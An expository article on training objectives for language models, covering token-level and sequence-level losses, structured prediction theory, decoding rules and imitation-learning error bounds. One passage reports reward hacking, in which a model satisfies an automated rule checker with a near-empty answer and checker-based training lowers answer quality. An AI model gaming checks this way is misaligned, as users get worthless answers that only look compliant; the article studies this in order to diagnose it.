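# Sequence-Level and Token-Level Objectives in Fine-Tuning: What Structured Prediction Theory Predicts

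## Generating text token by token, and two ways to train it

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers first train it on a very large body of text and then fine-tune it, which means adjusting it for a purpose such as answering questions or solving mathematics problems. Broadly, they can either collect good answers and train the model to copy them piece by piece, or let the model write complete answers, score each one, and train the model towards higher scores. Most developers do some of both. *WildTrace* (2026) describes the typical recipe as a mix of supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and is trained on their scores.

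The choice between training a model to copy each part of an output and scoring the output as a whole predates large language models. Researchers in structured prediction, the branch of machine learning that deals with outputs made of many interdependent parts, such as translations, have long had to decide whether to compute a training loss on the parts or on the whole output. Imitation learning, which developed largely around robots and self-driving cars, studies what happens when a system that learned by copying an expert has to act alone.

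Most of what follows uses one example, in which a user asks for a 1,000-token explanation of how vaccines work without any commas. It is easy to write one sentence without a comma but harder to avoid commas for the whole text. A program can check the rule, which makes it convenient for research. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called IFBench from 58 rules of this kind, one of which requires two statements for every question, and wrote a short checking function for each. Models do seem to follow constraints less reliably in longer texts. In the tests reported in *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026), most models kept to their constraints in texts of 5 to 50 sections but did much worse beyond that. In a 500-section text with 100 constrained sections, no model got more than 40 of those 100 right. The models tested included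 DeepSeek-R1 and the small Qwen3-8B, which are well behind today's best.

### Writing as a series of decisions

The pieces of text are tokens: words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Write $x$ for the user's prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for the response. At step $t$ the model receives the prefix, which is the prompt plus everything written so far, $(x, y_{<t})$, and gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The software draws one token, appends it to the prefix and repeats until it draws a marker that ends the response. The probability of a whole response is then a product:

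$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that any distribution over sequences factors into next-token probabilities like these, so no generality is lost by writing it this way.

The letter $\pi$ comes from reinforcement learning, where it stands for a policy, which gives a probability to each possible action in each possible state. Here the prefix is the state and the next token is the action. The next state is just the old prefix with the chosen token added, so the current state and action fully determine it. Tokens in the prefix can't be removed, so if commas are banned and the model writes one at token 300, nothing it writes later can fix the violation. Some other violations can be fixed. A writer who has asked too many questions can restore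 the two-to-one ratio of statements to questions by adding a few statements. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) notes that when a model uses tools, the state must also include whatever the tools return.

A coarser description of the same process treats the prompt as the only state and the entire response as a single action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) observe in *From r to Q* that standard reinforcement learning from human feedback mixes the two descriptions. The reward model scores a complete response as one action, and the training algorithm then assigns that score to the last token and optimizes token by token. So a method can be "sequence-level" at one stage and "token-level" at another.

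### What supervised fine-tuning fits

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a fixed set $D$ of prompts with good responses and minimizes

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Each term is small when the model gave high probability to the token that the demonstration contains at that point. In imitation learning the same procedure goes by the name of behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss.

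The alternative is to pick a function $R(x,y)$ that scores a complete response and to maximize the expected score of what the model itself writes:

$$J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\right].$$

For the vaccine answer, let $R$ be 1 if the response contains no comma and 0 otherwise. Then $J$ is the probability that a newly sampled answer contains no comma. Sampling tokens is a discrete step that cannot be differentiated through, so maximizing $J$ usually requires policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of sampled responses that scored well.

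It is tempting to conclude that SFT teaches a model about tokens and reward training teaches it about sequences. That is wrong, and one line of algebra shows why. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

If the tokens of a three-token response have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole response has probability 0.36. The logarithms of the token probabilities are about −0.69, −0.22 and −0.11, which add up to −1.02, the logarithm of 0.36. Minimizing the SFT loss therefore means choosing the model that makes the complete demonstrations most probable, which is ordinary maximum likelihood over whole sequences. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, an early paper on training text generators with reinforcement learning, wrote out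 this identity under the heading of word-level training, and added that the loss teaches the model to predict the next word without considering the whole sequence. The label is a fair description of how the loss splits up, but it is misleading about what the loss fits, which is the probability of whole sequences.

A loss can be a sum over tokens without being the log-probability of anything. One example is the number of positions at which the model's top guess differs from the demonstration. Rohatgi and colleagues use "next-token prediction" for all losses that sum over tokens, of which the logarithmic loss is the most common. The differences among these losses matter for long sequences.

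SFT does not, however, distinguish serious mistakes from harmless ones. Suppose token 300 of the demonstration is "and", and the model gives it a probability of 0.98. The loss at that position is −log 0.98 whether the other 0.02 is on "plus", which would be harmless, or on a comma, which would ruin the answer. With unlimited data and a model able to match the demonstrator exactly, this would not matter, because the model would end up producing commas as rarely as the demonstrator does. Real training leaves some error, and it then matters a good deal which tokens receive the misplaced probability. $R$, unlike the likelihood of that one demonstration, depends on whether the model produces "plus" or a comma.

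### Three choices and four methods

Comparisons of the two approaches often change several things at once. For example, *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) contrasts next-token prediction under teacher forcing with sequence-level behaviour under the model's own rollouts. In teacher forcing, the prefix always comes from the reference text during training, while a rollout is a response sampled from the model. The two sides therefore differ in both the unit (token or sequence) and the source of the text (reference or model), and either can be changed without the other.

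Ranzato and colleagues had already listed them as separate properties in 2015. One method they discussed, Data as Demonstrator, sometimes feeds the model its own previous word during training but keeps the word-by-word loss, with the next word of the reference as the target. That target may not fit what the model has written. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far produced "I took a walk", the method pushes it to write "walk" again.

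That failure introduces a third choice, the kind of training signal. A demonstration provides one token to imitate at each position, while a teacher model can supply its probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. A preference records which of two responses is better, and a reward is a numerical score. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues, 2026) explains that when the demonstrations are sampled from the teacher, imitating them has, on average, the same optimum as matching the teacher's probabilities under the usual measure of mismatch. The two methods can still produce different models when data is limited and the student is small.

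The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods first by who or what wrote the training text, then by the form of the loss, because the source of the text determines which of the model's own failures training can address. Text sampled from the model being trained is on-policy. The related term "offline" means that the dataset is fixed. Answers that the model wrote last week were on-policy then, but they are no longer on-policy if training has changed the model since.

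Direct preference optimization (DPO) shows how the choices come apart. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a reward objective like $J$ with a penalty for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood after SFT. They showed that one can pursue this objective without sampling during training, given a fixed set of pairs in which someone preferred response $y^+$ to response $y^-$. The loss for one pair is

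$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each logarithm inside is a sum over tokens, but the outer function ties the two sums together, so the loss does not separate into one term per token. How hard it pushes on any token depends on how the model currently ranks the two complete responses. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, describe DPO as a classification problem over whole responses. For the comma rule, $y^+$ would be an answer without commas and $y^-$ one with them. Pyatkin and colleagues built pairs in just this manner: they sampled answers from five other models and used their checking functions to sort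 the answers that met every constraint from those that broke at least one.

In the fourth method, on-policy distillation, the student model generates text and a teacher model scores each token. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares training methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and learning only who won. Training on a teacher's text is like watching a grandmaster, whose positions a beginner will rarely reach. On-policy distillation is like playing with a coach who grades every move. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (2026) describes the teacher's signal as dense, because it arrives at every prefix, but also local, because it depends on the next-token prediction there and not on how the response turns out.

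| Method | Unit scored | Who wrote the text | Signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Token | Expert (a person or a teacher model) | Demonstration |
| Offline preference optimization (DPO) | Pair of whole responses | Fixed set, often from an earlier model or other models | Preference |
| On-policy distillation | Token | The model in training | Teacher's probabilities |
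| Reinforcement learning on outcomes | Whole response | The model in training | Reward |

These are the standard forms, but nearly every cell has variants. For instance, some reinforcement learning methods score each step of a response, and some preference training methods draw fresh samples.

### Horizon, regret and exposure bias

The horizon, $H$, is the number of steps in a sequence, and it is used to describe how a copy's performance depends on length. For a single response, $H$ is the maximum number of tokens, which is 1,000 in the vaccine example. For a conversation, it can be more natural to count turns.

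Regret is the expert's expected reward minus the learner's, $J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi)$, where $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy and $\hat\pi$ the learned one. If the expert's answers are free of commas 95% of the time and the learner's 60% of the time, the regret is 0.35. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) stress in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the learner observes only the expert's behaviour, never the reward, and that the expert need not be optimal. Regret can therefore be negative if the learner outperforms the expert, but pure imitation does not train the learner to do so. Regret also depends on the scale of the reward. A single pass-or-fail check keeps the total reward between 0 and 1 at any length. If each comma-free token earned one point instead, the total could reach 1,000, and regret could grow with $H$ merely because the maximum reward does.

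Exposure bias is the mismatch between training on reference prefixes and generating from the model's own. The demonstrations for the vaccine answer contain no commas, so SFT never trains the model on a prefix that already breaks the rule. If the model writes a comma at token 300, it must generate the remaining 700 tokens from prefixes unlike any in its training data, and it may well keep using commas. Researchers disagree about how much such errors compound as $H$ grows.

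Wang and colleagues turn the mismatch into a number. They measure how far the student's next-token probabilities are from the teacher's on prefixes that the student wrote, and subtract the same quantity measured on prefixes that the teacher wrote:

$$\text{EB}(\pi_\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{student prefixes}}(\pi_\theta) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher prefixes}}(\pi_\theta).$$

The subtraction is useful because the two terms can change separately. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was distilled into a 3-billion-parameter one, adding sampled tokens to a loss on the teacher's probabilities made the student match the teacher less closely on the teacher's prefixes. But the student did better on benchmarks, because the gap between the two terms shrank by more than the fit worsened. A low training loss therefore doesn't fully predict how a model behaves on its own text.

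### When does scoring the whole beat copying the parts?

Scoring whole answers deals with some of these problems directly. The model trains on its own text and loses the reward if it writes a comma at token 300. But $R$ measures only what somebody built into it, so an empty answer would also pass a check for commas. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro had to answer a request using exactly five numbers. It returned "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and got full marks from the checker. Judges gave the content 2 out of 10, against 9.33 for the model's answer to the same request without the rule. Training on such checks can make this worse. Across five model configurations, reinforcement learning with the checker as reward raised rule-keeping on IFBench from 27 to 45 out of 100 but lowered the average quality of the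 answers from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. A good demonstration, however, shows the model much that nobody wrote down as a rule, such as that the answer should explain vaccines.

The question is when training on a score for the whole answer gives lower regret than training to copy each token, with regret measured on what people want from the answer. Experiments that only compare SFT with reinforcement learning are a poor way to settle this, because the two differ in every column of the table and we can't tell which difference caused a win for either. A cleaner test changes one column at a time, for instance by matching the same teacher's probabilities first on the teacher's text and then on the student's.

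## Which loss matches which goal

Regret depends on how serious each mistake is, which varies with the task. One odd word in a page of translation hardly matters, but one wrong character makes a password useless. Structured prediction represents this with a task loss $L(\hat y, y)$, which measures how bad it is to produce $\hat y$ when the correct output is $y$. Both $\hat y$ and $y$ are complete outputs, such as sentences or parse trees.

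The Hamming loss is the share of positions at which $\hat y$ and $y$ differ, so a ten-token answer with one wrong token has a loss of 0.1. The 0-1 sequence loss is 0 if the two sequences match everywhere and 1 otherwise, so the same answer has a loss of 1. Neither is a good measure of free text, since a good paraphrase can differ from the reference at almost every position. But both are simple enough for exact results, and the best answer can depend on which one is used.

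### One distribution, two best answers

Suppose an output has two positions, each holding a or b. The correct output is "aa" with probability 0.4, "ba" with probability 0.3 and "bb" with probability 0.3. Someone who knows these probabilities must make one guess.

| Guess | Expected wrong positions | Chance of any mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| aa | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| ba | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| bb | 1.1 | 0.7 |
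| ab | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The first position is b with probability 0.6, because "ba" and "bb" both start with it, and the second is a with probability 0.7. Choosing the more probable letter at each position gives "ba", which has 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 wrong positions on average, or a Hamming loss of 0.35. The most probable sequence is "aa", which has 0.9 wrong positions on average but is more likely to be entirely right. Which guess is better depends on whether a half-right answer has any value, and more data would not change that, because the probabilities are already exact.

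### Surrogates and calibration

Both task losses are hard to train on directly. A small change in a model's parameters usually leaves its top guess unchanged, so the loss is flat almost everywhere and gives no direction for improvement. Developers instead minimize a surrogate loss, a smoother function of the model's scores, and then use a decoding rule to turn the scores into an output. The logarithmic loss used in SFT is one such surrogate.

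A surrogate is consistent for a task loss if minimizing it also minimizes the expected task loss after decoding, given unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. Real training stops short of this limit, so Osokin, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2017), in *On Structured Prediction Theory with Calibrated Convex Surrogate Losses*, studied the calibration function $H(\varepsilon)$. This is the smallest amount by which a predictor's expected surrogate loss can exceed its minimum while its expected task loss is at least $\varepsilon$ above the best possible. Broadly, if training brings the surrogate loss to within $H(\varepsilon)$ of its minimum, the task loss is within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum. A consistent surrogate has $H(\varepsilon) > 0$ for every positive $\varepsilon$, but if $H(\varepsilon)$ is tiny, the guarantee is of little use.

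Their exact results are for a quadratic surrogate. The model gives a score $f_c$ to each of the $k$ possible outputs, and the loss is

$$\Phi(f, y) = \frac{1}{2k}\sum_{c=1}^{k}\bigl(f_c + L(c,y)\bigr)^2,$$

which pushes the score of each candidate towards minus its expected cost. The candidate with the highest score is then the one with the lowest expected cost, whatever the task loss. How precisely one has to fit the scores is another matter. For the 0-1 loss, $H(\varepsilon) = \varepsilon^2/4k$, and for the Hamming loss over $T$ two-valued positions it is $\varepsilon^2/8T$. With 20 positions there are about a million possible outputs. To get within 0.1 of the best task loss, training has to bring the surrogate to within about 0.00006 of its minimum for the Hamming loss, but to within 0.0000000024 for the 0-1 loss. The number of training examples in the guarantee grows with $1/H(\varepsilon)^2$,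 and Osokin and colleagues conclude that the 0-1 loss is ill-suited to structured prediction.

The Hamming result holds when the score of a sequence is a sum of separate scores for its positions. If the model can give any score to any sequence, $H$ is at most $\varepsilon^2/2k$ for the Hamming loss too, so a task loss that gives partial credit helps only if the model's scores have the same structure as the loss.

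These are also worst-case results about a surrogate that developers do not normally use to fine-tune language models. The logarithmic loss does much better on this measure. *A General Theory for Structured Prediction with Smooth Convex Surrogates* (Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi, 2019) derives a lower bound of $\varepsilon^2/8$ on its calibration function for the 0-1 loss, regardless of the number of classes. If we treat every complete sequence as a class, the exponential factor $k$ disappears. Length still matters, because the excess logarithmic loss of a sequence is a sum over its tokens. To guarantee $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for a 1,000-token answer, the whole sum has to stay below 0.00125, or about a millionth per token. That precision is enough in the worst case, and many tasks will need far less.

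Osokin and colleagues also analysed the block 0-1 loss, which is closer to how people usually score a language model's answers. It sorts all outputs into $b$ groups of equal size and equals 1 only if the output is in the wrong group. For this loss, $H(\varepsilon) = \varepsilon^2/4b$, which depends on the number of groups and not on the number of sequences. The comma rule sorts answers into two groups, though of very unequal size, and a mathematics question graded on its final answer has one group per possible answer. Pass-or-fail scoring of a long response may therefore be easier to learn than the 0-1 sequence loss. However, the result assumes a model that gives every output in a group the same score, whereas a language model gives each wording its own probability.

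### Why separate predictions fail and next-token predictions don't

SFT minimizes a sum of token losses, and a theorem seems to count against this. *On the inconsistency of separable losses for structured prediction* (Corro, 2023) studies programs that find names in text by tagging each word as B (a name begins here), I (inside a name) or O (outside any name). A common shortcut is to give each word its own classifier, which ignores the other words' tags, and add up the classifiers' logarithmic losses. Corro proved that this sum is not consistent for the 0-1 loss, which means that even with infinite data, the model may fail to predict the most probable tag sequence.

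The counterexample needs only two words. The sequence BI, a single two-word name, has probability 0.3. BB and OB have 0.2 each, and BO and OO have 0.15 each. The classifiers learn how often each tag occurs at each position. B has probability 0.65 on the first word and 0.4 on the second, where I has 0.3. Multiplying these gives BB a score of 0.26 and BI only 0.195, so the program reports two one-word names. Corro showed that the logarithmic loss of the whole tag sequence gets this case right with the same kind of tag scores, and that it is consistent in general under mild conditions, mainly that the model's scores can represent the true probabilities.

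The next-token loss belongs with the whole-sequence loss here, because each of its terms conditions on the tokens before it. In the two-letter example, separate classifiers would learn that the first letter is "a" 40% of the time and the second is "a" 70% of the time. Multiplying their probabilities gives 0.42 for "ba", only 0.28 for "aa", and 0.12 for "ab", which never occurs. A next-token model learns what follows each first letter: "a" is always followed by "a", and "b" is followed by either letter equally often. Its probabilities are 0.4 × 1 for "aa" and 0.6 × 0.5 for each of "ba" and "bb", which match the true distribution. So Corro's result doesn't count against ordinary SFT, though it would apply to a model that predicted all the tokens of an answer independently.

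Corro is also cautious about the theorem's practical importance. Separable losses are common in state-of-the-art taggers and parsers and work well there, so consistency may not be what determines performance.

A loss that compares complete sequences can also be inconsistent. Max-margin training, the method behind structured support vector machines, teaches a model to score the correct output above every rival by a margin that grows with the rival's task loss. Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach (2021) proved in *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses* that this method can be consistent only under highly restrictive conditions on the task loss. Osokin and colleagues note that, for the 0-1 loss, the multi-class method that max-margin training builds on is inconsistent unless one output has a probability of at least one half. No sequence in the two-letter example is that probable, and the expected max-margin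 loss is lowest when "aa", "ba" and "bb" all have the same score. Max-margin training therefore removes the preference for "aa" that next-token training produces.

### The decoder's share of the work

A model with exactly the right probabilities still needs a rule for choosing an output. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. In the two-letter example, it starts with b, which has probability 0.6, so it cannot produce "aa", the most probable sequence. The second step is a tie between a and b. Choosing a gives "ba", the best answer for the Hamming loss, while choosing b gives "bb", the worst for that loss of the three sequences that occur.

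Sampling does worse than the best single guess on both losses, with 0.9 wrong positions on average and a 66% chance of some mistake. But it is the right rule if the goal is to reproduce the range of the demonstrator's answers, which may be the goal for a model that writes stories. Trauger and Tewari (2025) proved more generally, in *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs*, that plain sampling always reproduces the true distribution over sequences if training has made the next-token probabilities correct. Sampling at a temperature other than 1, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities, does so only if the distribution is uniform or has a single possible output.

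For the Hamming and 0-1 losses they found the opposite: any decoder that sometimes outputs a suboptimal sequence is suboptimal, so randomness never helps. They also proved that if a decoder can only query the model for next-token probabilities, finding the best sequence for every distribution takes time exponential in the sequence length. Greedy decoding is fast but optimal only for some distributions. In their simulations with small random Markov chains, greedy decoding and variants that look a few tokens ahead missed the best sequence for the Hamming loss about 10% of the time, even when sequences were short and the probabilities strongly favoured a few outcomes.

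Minimum Bayes risk decoding puts the task loss into the decoding rule. It chooses the output with the lowest expected loss under the model's own distribution:

$$\hat y = \arg\min_{y'} \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, L(y', y).$$

With the 0-1 loss this gives the most probable sequence, "aa", and with the Hamming loss it gives the most probable token at each position, "ba". The same trained model serves both goals. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) describes the exact calculation as doubly intractable, because both the search and the sum run over all possible strings. In practice, people sample several responses and pick the one that agrees best with the rest. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (2023) shows that several popular techniques are special cases of this method, including self-consistency, which samples several solutions and takes the most common final answer.

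*Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) bounds how far the sampled version falls short of the ideal, for measures of quality that behave like a similarity between text embeddings. Part of the bound comes from sampling and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes about four times as many samples. The rest depends on the distance between the model's distribution and the human one, so only a better model can reduce it.

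There is some evidence that matching the decoder to the loss helps on real questions. In *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026) asked models questions with several correct answers, drew 20 responses to each and kept every item that appeared in at least half of them. This is the minimum Bayes risk choice for the Hamming loss, which they computed as the number of wrong and missing items. With Gemma-3-12B, a small model from 2025, the average error was 0.601, against 0.714 for greedy decoding and 0.692 for the most common complete set of answers. On trivia questions with a single answer, the method barely lowered the error rate, from 0.418 to 0.416. This is expected, because with a single answer the method picks the most common response, which is usually the same as the greedy one.

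Their method can also give odd results. If one sample says the Pacific borders the United States, another says the Atlantic and a third says the Indian Ocean, no ocean has a majority, so the best answer under Hamming loss is an empty list. Tomov and colleagues present this as a way for the model to abstain when it is unsure. That is reasonable if a wrong item is as bad as a missing one, but a user who would rather have a guess needs a different loss.

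### Putting the task loss into training

One can also build the task loss into the surrogate, so that taking the highest-scoring output is the right decoding rule. Older attempts often failed at this. According to *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024), Mao and colleagues showed in 2023 that existing losses for structured prediction lacked consistency, and they proposed new ones with $\mathcal{H}$-consistency guarantees. These guarantees apply to the class of models being trained rather than to all possible functions, and they bound the task loss at every stage, not only in the limit.

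Under the 2023 bounds, the excess task loss could be as large as the square root of the excess surrogate loss. Ignoring constants, an excess surrogate loss of 0.0001 could still mean an excess task loss of 0.01. In *Linear-Core Surrogates*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) improved this rate with a smooth loss that is linear near the decision boundary. They proved that, with this loss, the excess task loss is no larger than the excess surrogate loss, apart from correction terms for what the model class cannot fit.

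The benefit of this for a language model is less clear. The proof assumes that the model class can give any score to any output, which a network of limited size cannot do. The loss also has a term for every pair of possible outputs, so its own excess may be enormous when the outputs are long texts, and a linear bound would then be of little use. Mohri and Zhong avoid computing the full sum by sampling from it, and their structured-output experiments were on sequence tagging, where training ran up to 23 times faster than with a structured support vector machine.

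The choice of decoding rule can help bound the task loss even before the model has converged. *Non-Stationary Online Structured Prediction with Surrogate Losses* (2025) combines randomized decoding with Fenchel–Young surrogate losses and, under suitable conditions, keeps the expected task loss strictly below the surrogate loss. This is consistent with Trauger and Tewari, who assume that the model's probabilities are already correct. While the probabilities are still wrong, a deterministic rule can choose a bad answer with certainty, and randomizing the choice limits the expected loss.

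### What is left for sequence-level training to do

With unlimited data and a large enough model, likelihood training recovers the demonstrator's distribution over complete responses, and minimum Bayes risk decoding then finds the best output for any task loss. Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi make the more general point that a surrogate loss that recovers the full distribution can serve many task losses by changing only the decoding step. So a sequence-level objective is not preferable merely because SFT sums its loss over tokens.

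The case for sequence-level training depends on limited data, limited model capacity or an imperfect teacher. With limited data, the model's probabilities will be inaccurate, and guarantees here need a measure of distance between distributions over whole sequences, such as the Hellinger distance. A model with too little capacity will make some errors, and SFT does not steer it towards harmless ones. The teacher may also make mistakes, which a model that copied it perfectly would repeat.

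The last of these limits is computation, which matters even when the rule is easy to check. If 60% of a model's answers about vaccines have no commas, a decoder that draws five answers and discards those with commas will have at least one left 99% of the time, with no further training. If only one answer in a thousand has no commas, the decoder needs a thousand attempts on average for every request, and it becomes worthwhile to train the model once so that it rarely writes them.

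## How small errors grow along a sequence: the classical bounds

A model fine-tuned on limited data has some chance of producing a wrong token at every step. It may still continue correctly after the error, with almost no further loss, or it may get the rest of the answer wrong. Between 2009 and 2014, researchers in structured prediction and imitation learning worked out how much the total error can grow with sequence length, and what kind of training limits that growth.

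### Why the loss can grow with the square of the length

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved an upper bound on the regret of behaviour cloning that grows with the square of the horizon $H$, the number of steps in a run. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 point, so a run earns at most $H$ points, and the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's in the states the expert reaches at step $t$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $\varepsilon_t$ over the run. A developer can estimate $\varepsilon$ by testing the learner on held-out demonstrations.

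The derivation follows the learner up to its first mistake. Until then it has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is in a state that the expert could have reached, and $\varepsilon_t$ applies. The probability that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that, the learner may be in a state that no demonstration covers. Nothing is known about its behaviour there, and in the worst case it loses every remaining point, which is $H - t + 1$ points counting the current step. Adding up the steps gives

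$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; H\varepsilon_1 + (H-1)\varepsilon_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_H \;\le\; H(\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_H) \;=\; H^2\varepsilon.$$

With $H = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound is 1,000 points. This equals the total available reward, so the bound is vacuous even though the learner agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time.

An example in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) shows that the loss can grow this fast. A learner loses nothing in a good state and one point per step in a bad state. Action $a$ keeps it in the good state, and a single action $b$ brings it back from the bad one. The expert never leaves the good state, so its demonstrations contain only $a$. Suppose the learner slips into the bad state with probability 0.001 at each step and then keeps choosing $a$, the only action it has seen. It loses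 4.8 points on average over 100 steps and 18.6 over 200, nearly four times as many. Over 1,000 steps it loses about 368.

Something similar can happen when a model predicts a sequence from its own earlier predictions. Suppose every letter in a sequence is the same as the one before, and a model trained on correct prefixes copies the previous letter with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise writes the other of two letters. One slip makes every later letter wrong until a second slip happens to reverse it. The expected number of wrong letters is

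$$\frac{H}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{H+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2},$$

a formula that Matti Kääriäinen derived in 2006 for a problem of this type. For 1,000 letters and $\varepsilon = 0.001$ it comes to 284, although the model slips only once on average. Spencer and colleagues describe a self-driving car with the same fault. Its training data show that a driver who is braking usually goes on braking, so the car learns to repeat its last action, and after braking once by mistake it doesn't stop.

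A learner with error rate $\varepsilon$ could behave as in these examples, but training does not always produce such a learner. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out that behaviour cloning matches the expert perfectly after a single demonstration in the example Ross and Bagnell used to show that their bound was tight. But they also proved that quadratic growth can affect every learning method, not just cloning. With $N$ demonstrations and $|S|$ possible states, every method loses at least about $|S|H^2/N$ points on some task. The hard tasks contain rare states that the demonstrations are likely to miss, and a learner that enters one may not recover before the end of the sequence. Later work showed that training with the logarithmic loss can avoid the quadratic term under suitable conditions.

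### SEARN: training on the learner's own prefixes

A year before Ross and Bagnell published their bound, *Search-based Structured Prediction* (Daumé, Langford and Marcu, 2009) proposed a way to avoid quadratic growth. Its algorithm, SEARN, builds an output through a sequence of decisions, each of which can depend on all the earlier ones, much as a language model does. It differs in its training examples, which take their prefixes from a policy that gradually becomes the learner's own and assign a loss to every possible next action.

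SEARN starts from a policy that has access to the correct answers for the training examples and always chooses the action that leads to the lowest final loss. In each round, SEARN runs the current policy on every training example. At each state along the way, it tries each possible action, lets the current policy finish the sequence, and measures the loss of the complete output. It then subtracts the loss from the best action available at that state, and trains a classifier to choose actions for which this difference is small. SEARN mixes the classifier into the policy, so that each decision comes from the new classifier with a small probability $\beta$ and from the old policy otherwise. After enough rounds the initial policy has almost no weight, and SEARN drops it because new inputs come without the correct answers it needs.

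In the vaccine example, the state might be the first 299 tokens of an answer without commas. If the policy usually completes such answers well, "and" and "plus" each add about 0 to the expected loss, while a comma adds nearly 1. SFT lacks this information about how each token choice affects the loss. SEARN also works with any loss computable on a complete output, including losses that aren't sums over positions.

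Daumé and colleagues proved that with $\beta = 1/H^3$ and $2H^3 \ln H$ rounds, the loss of the final policy is at most

$$L(\pi_{\text{initial}}) + 2H\,\ell_{\text{avg}}\ln H + \frac{(1+\ln H)\,c_{\max}}{H},$$

where $\ell_{\text{avg}}$ is the average cost of the classifiers' mistakes and $c_{\max}$ is the expected loss of the worst possible output. The middle term grows only slightly faster than $H$. The proof relies on changing the policy very slowly: with such a small $\beta$, the new classifier rarely makes more than one decision in a sequence, so its mistakes hardly ever combine.

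For 1,000 tokens, however, the theorem requires about 14 billion rounds. Daumé and colleagues call their settings pessimistic and in practice choose $\beta$ and the number of rounds using held-out data. Trying every action with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would also require 100 million completions per round for a single 1,000-token answer.

### DAgger: asking the expert about the learner's states

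Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced a simpler algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The first round is ordinary behaviour cloning. In each later round, the developer runs the current learner, asks the expert which action to take in each state the learner reached, adds these answers to the dataset, and retrains on the whole dataset. At the end, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation. The expert can also take some of the actions in early rounds, since a poor learner may otherwise spend its time in states a better one would never visit.

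In the two-state example, the learner eventually makes a mistake and enters the bad state, where the expert recommends $b$. Once the learner learns this, each mistake loses one point instead of all the remaining points, and its expected loss over 1,000 steps falls from 368 points to about 1.

The general guarantee comes from online learning theory, in which a learner chooses a policy each round and sees its loss only afterward. Here "regret" instead means how much worse the chosen policies did on average than the best single policy in hindsight. A method is no-regret if this gap shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

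Ross and colleagues define a policy's loss in round $i$ as how often it disagrees with the expert in the states that the learner of round $i$ visits. A learner's loss in its own round is therefore its error rate on the states it visits itself, which is what matters once it acts alone. Retraining on all past data is a no-regret method if the loss is strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. So if some policy fits the pooled data with error $\varepsilon$, the learners' average error on their own states approaches $\varepsilon$ or less, and at least one learner must do as well as that average.

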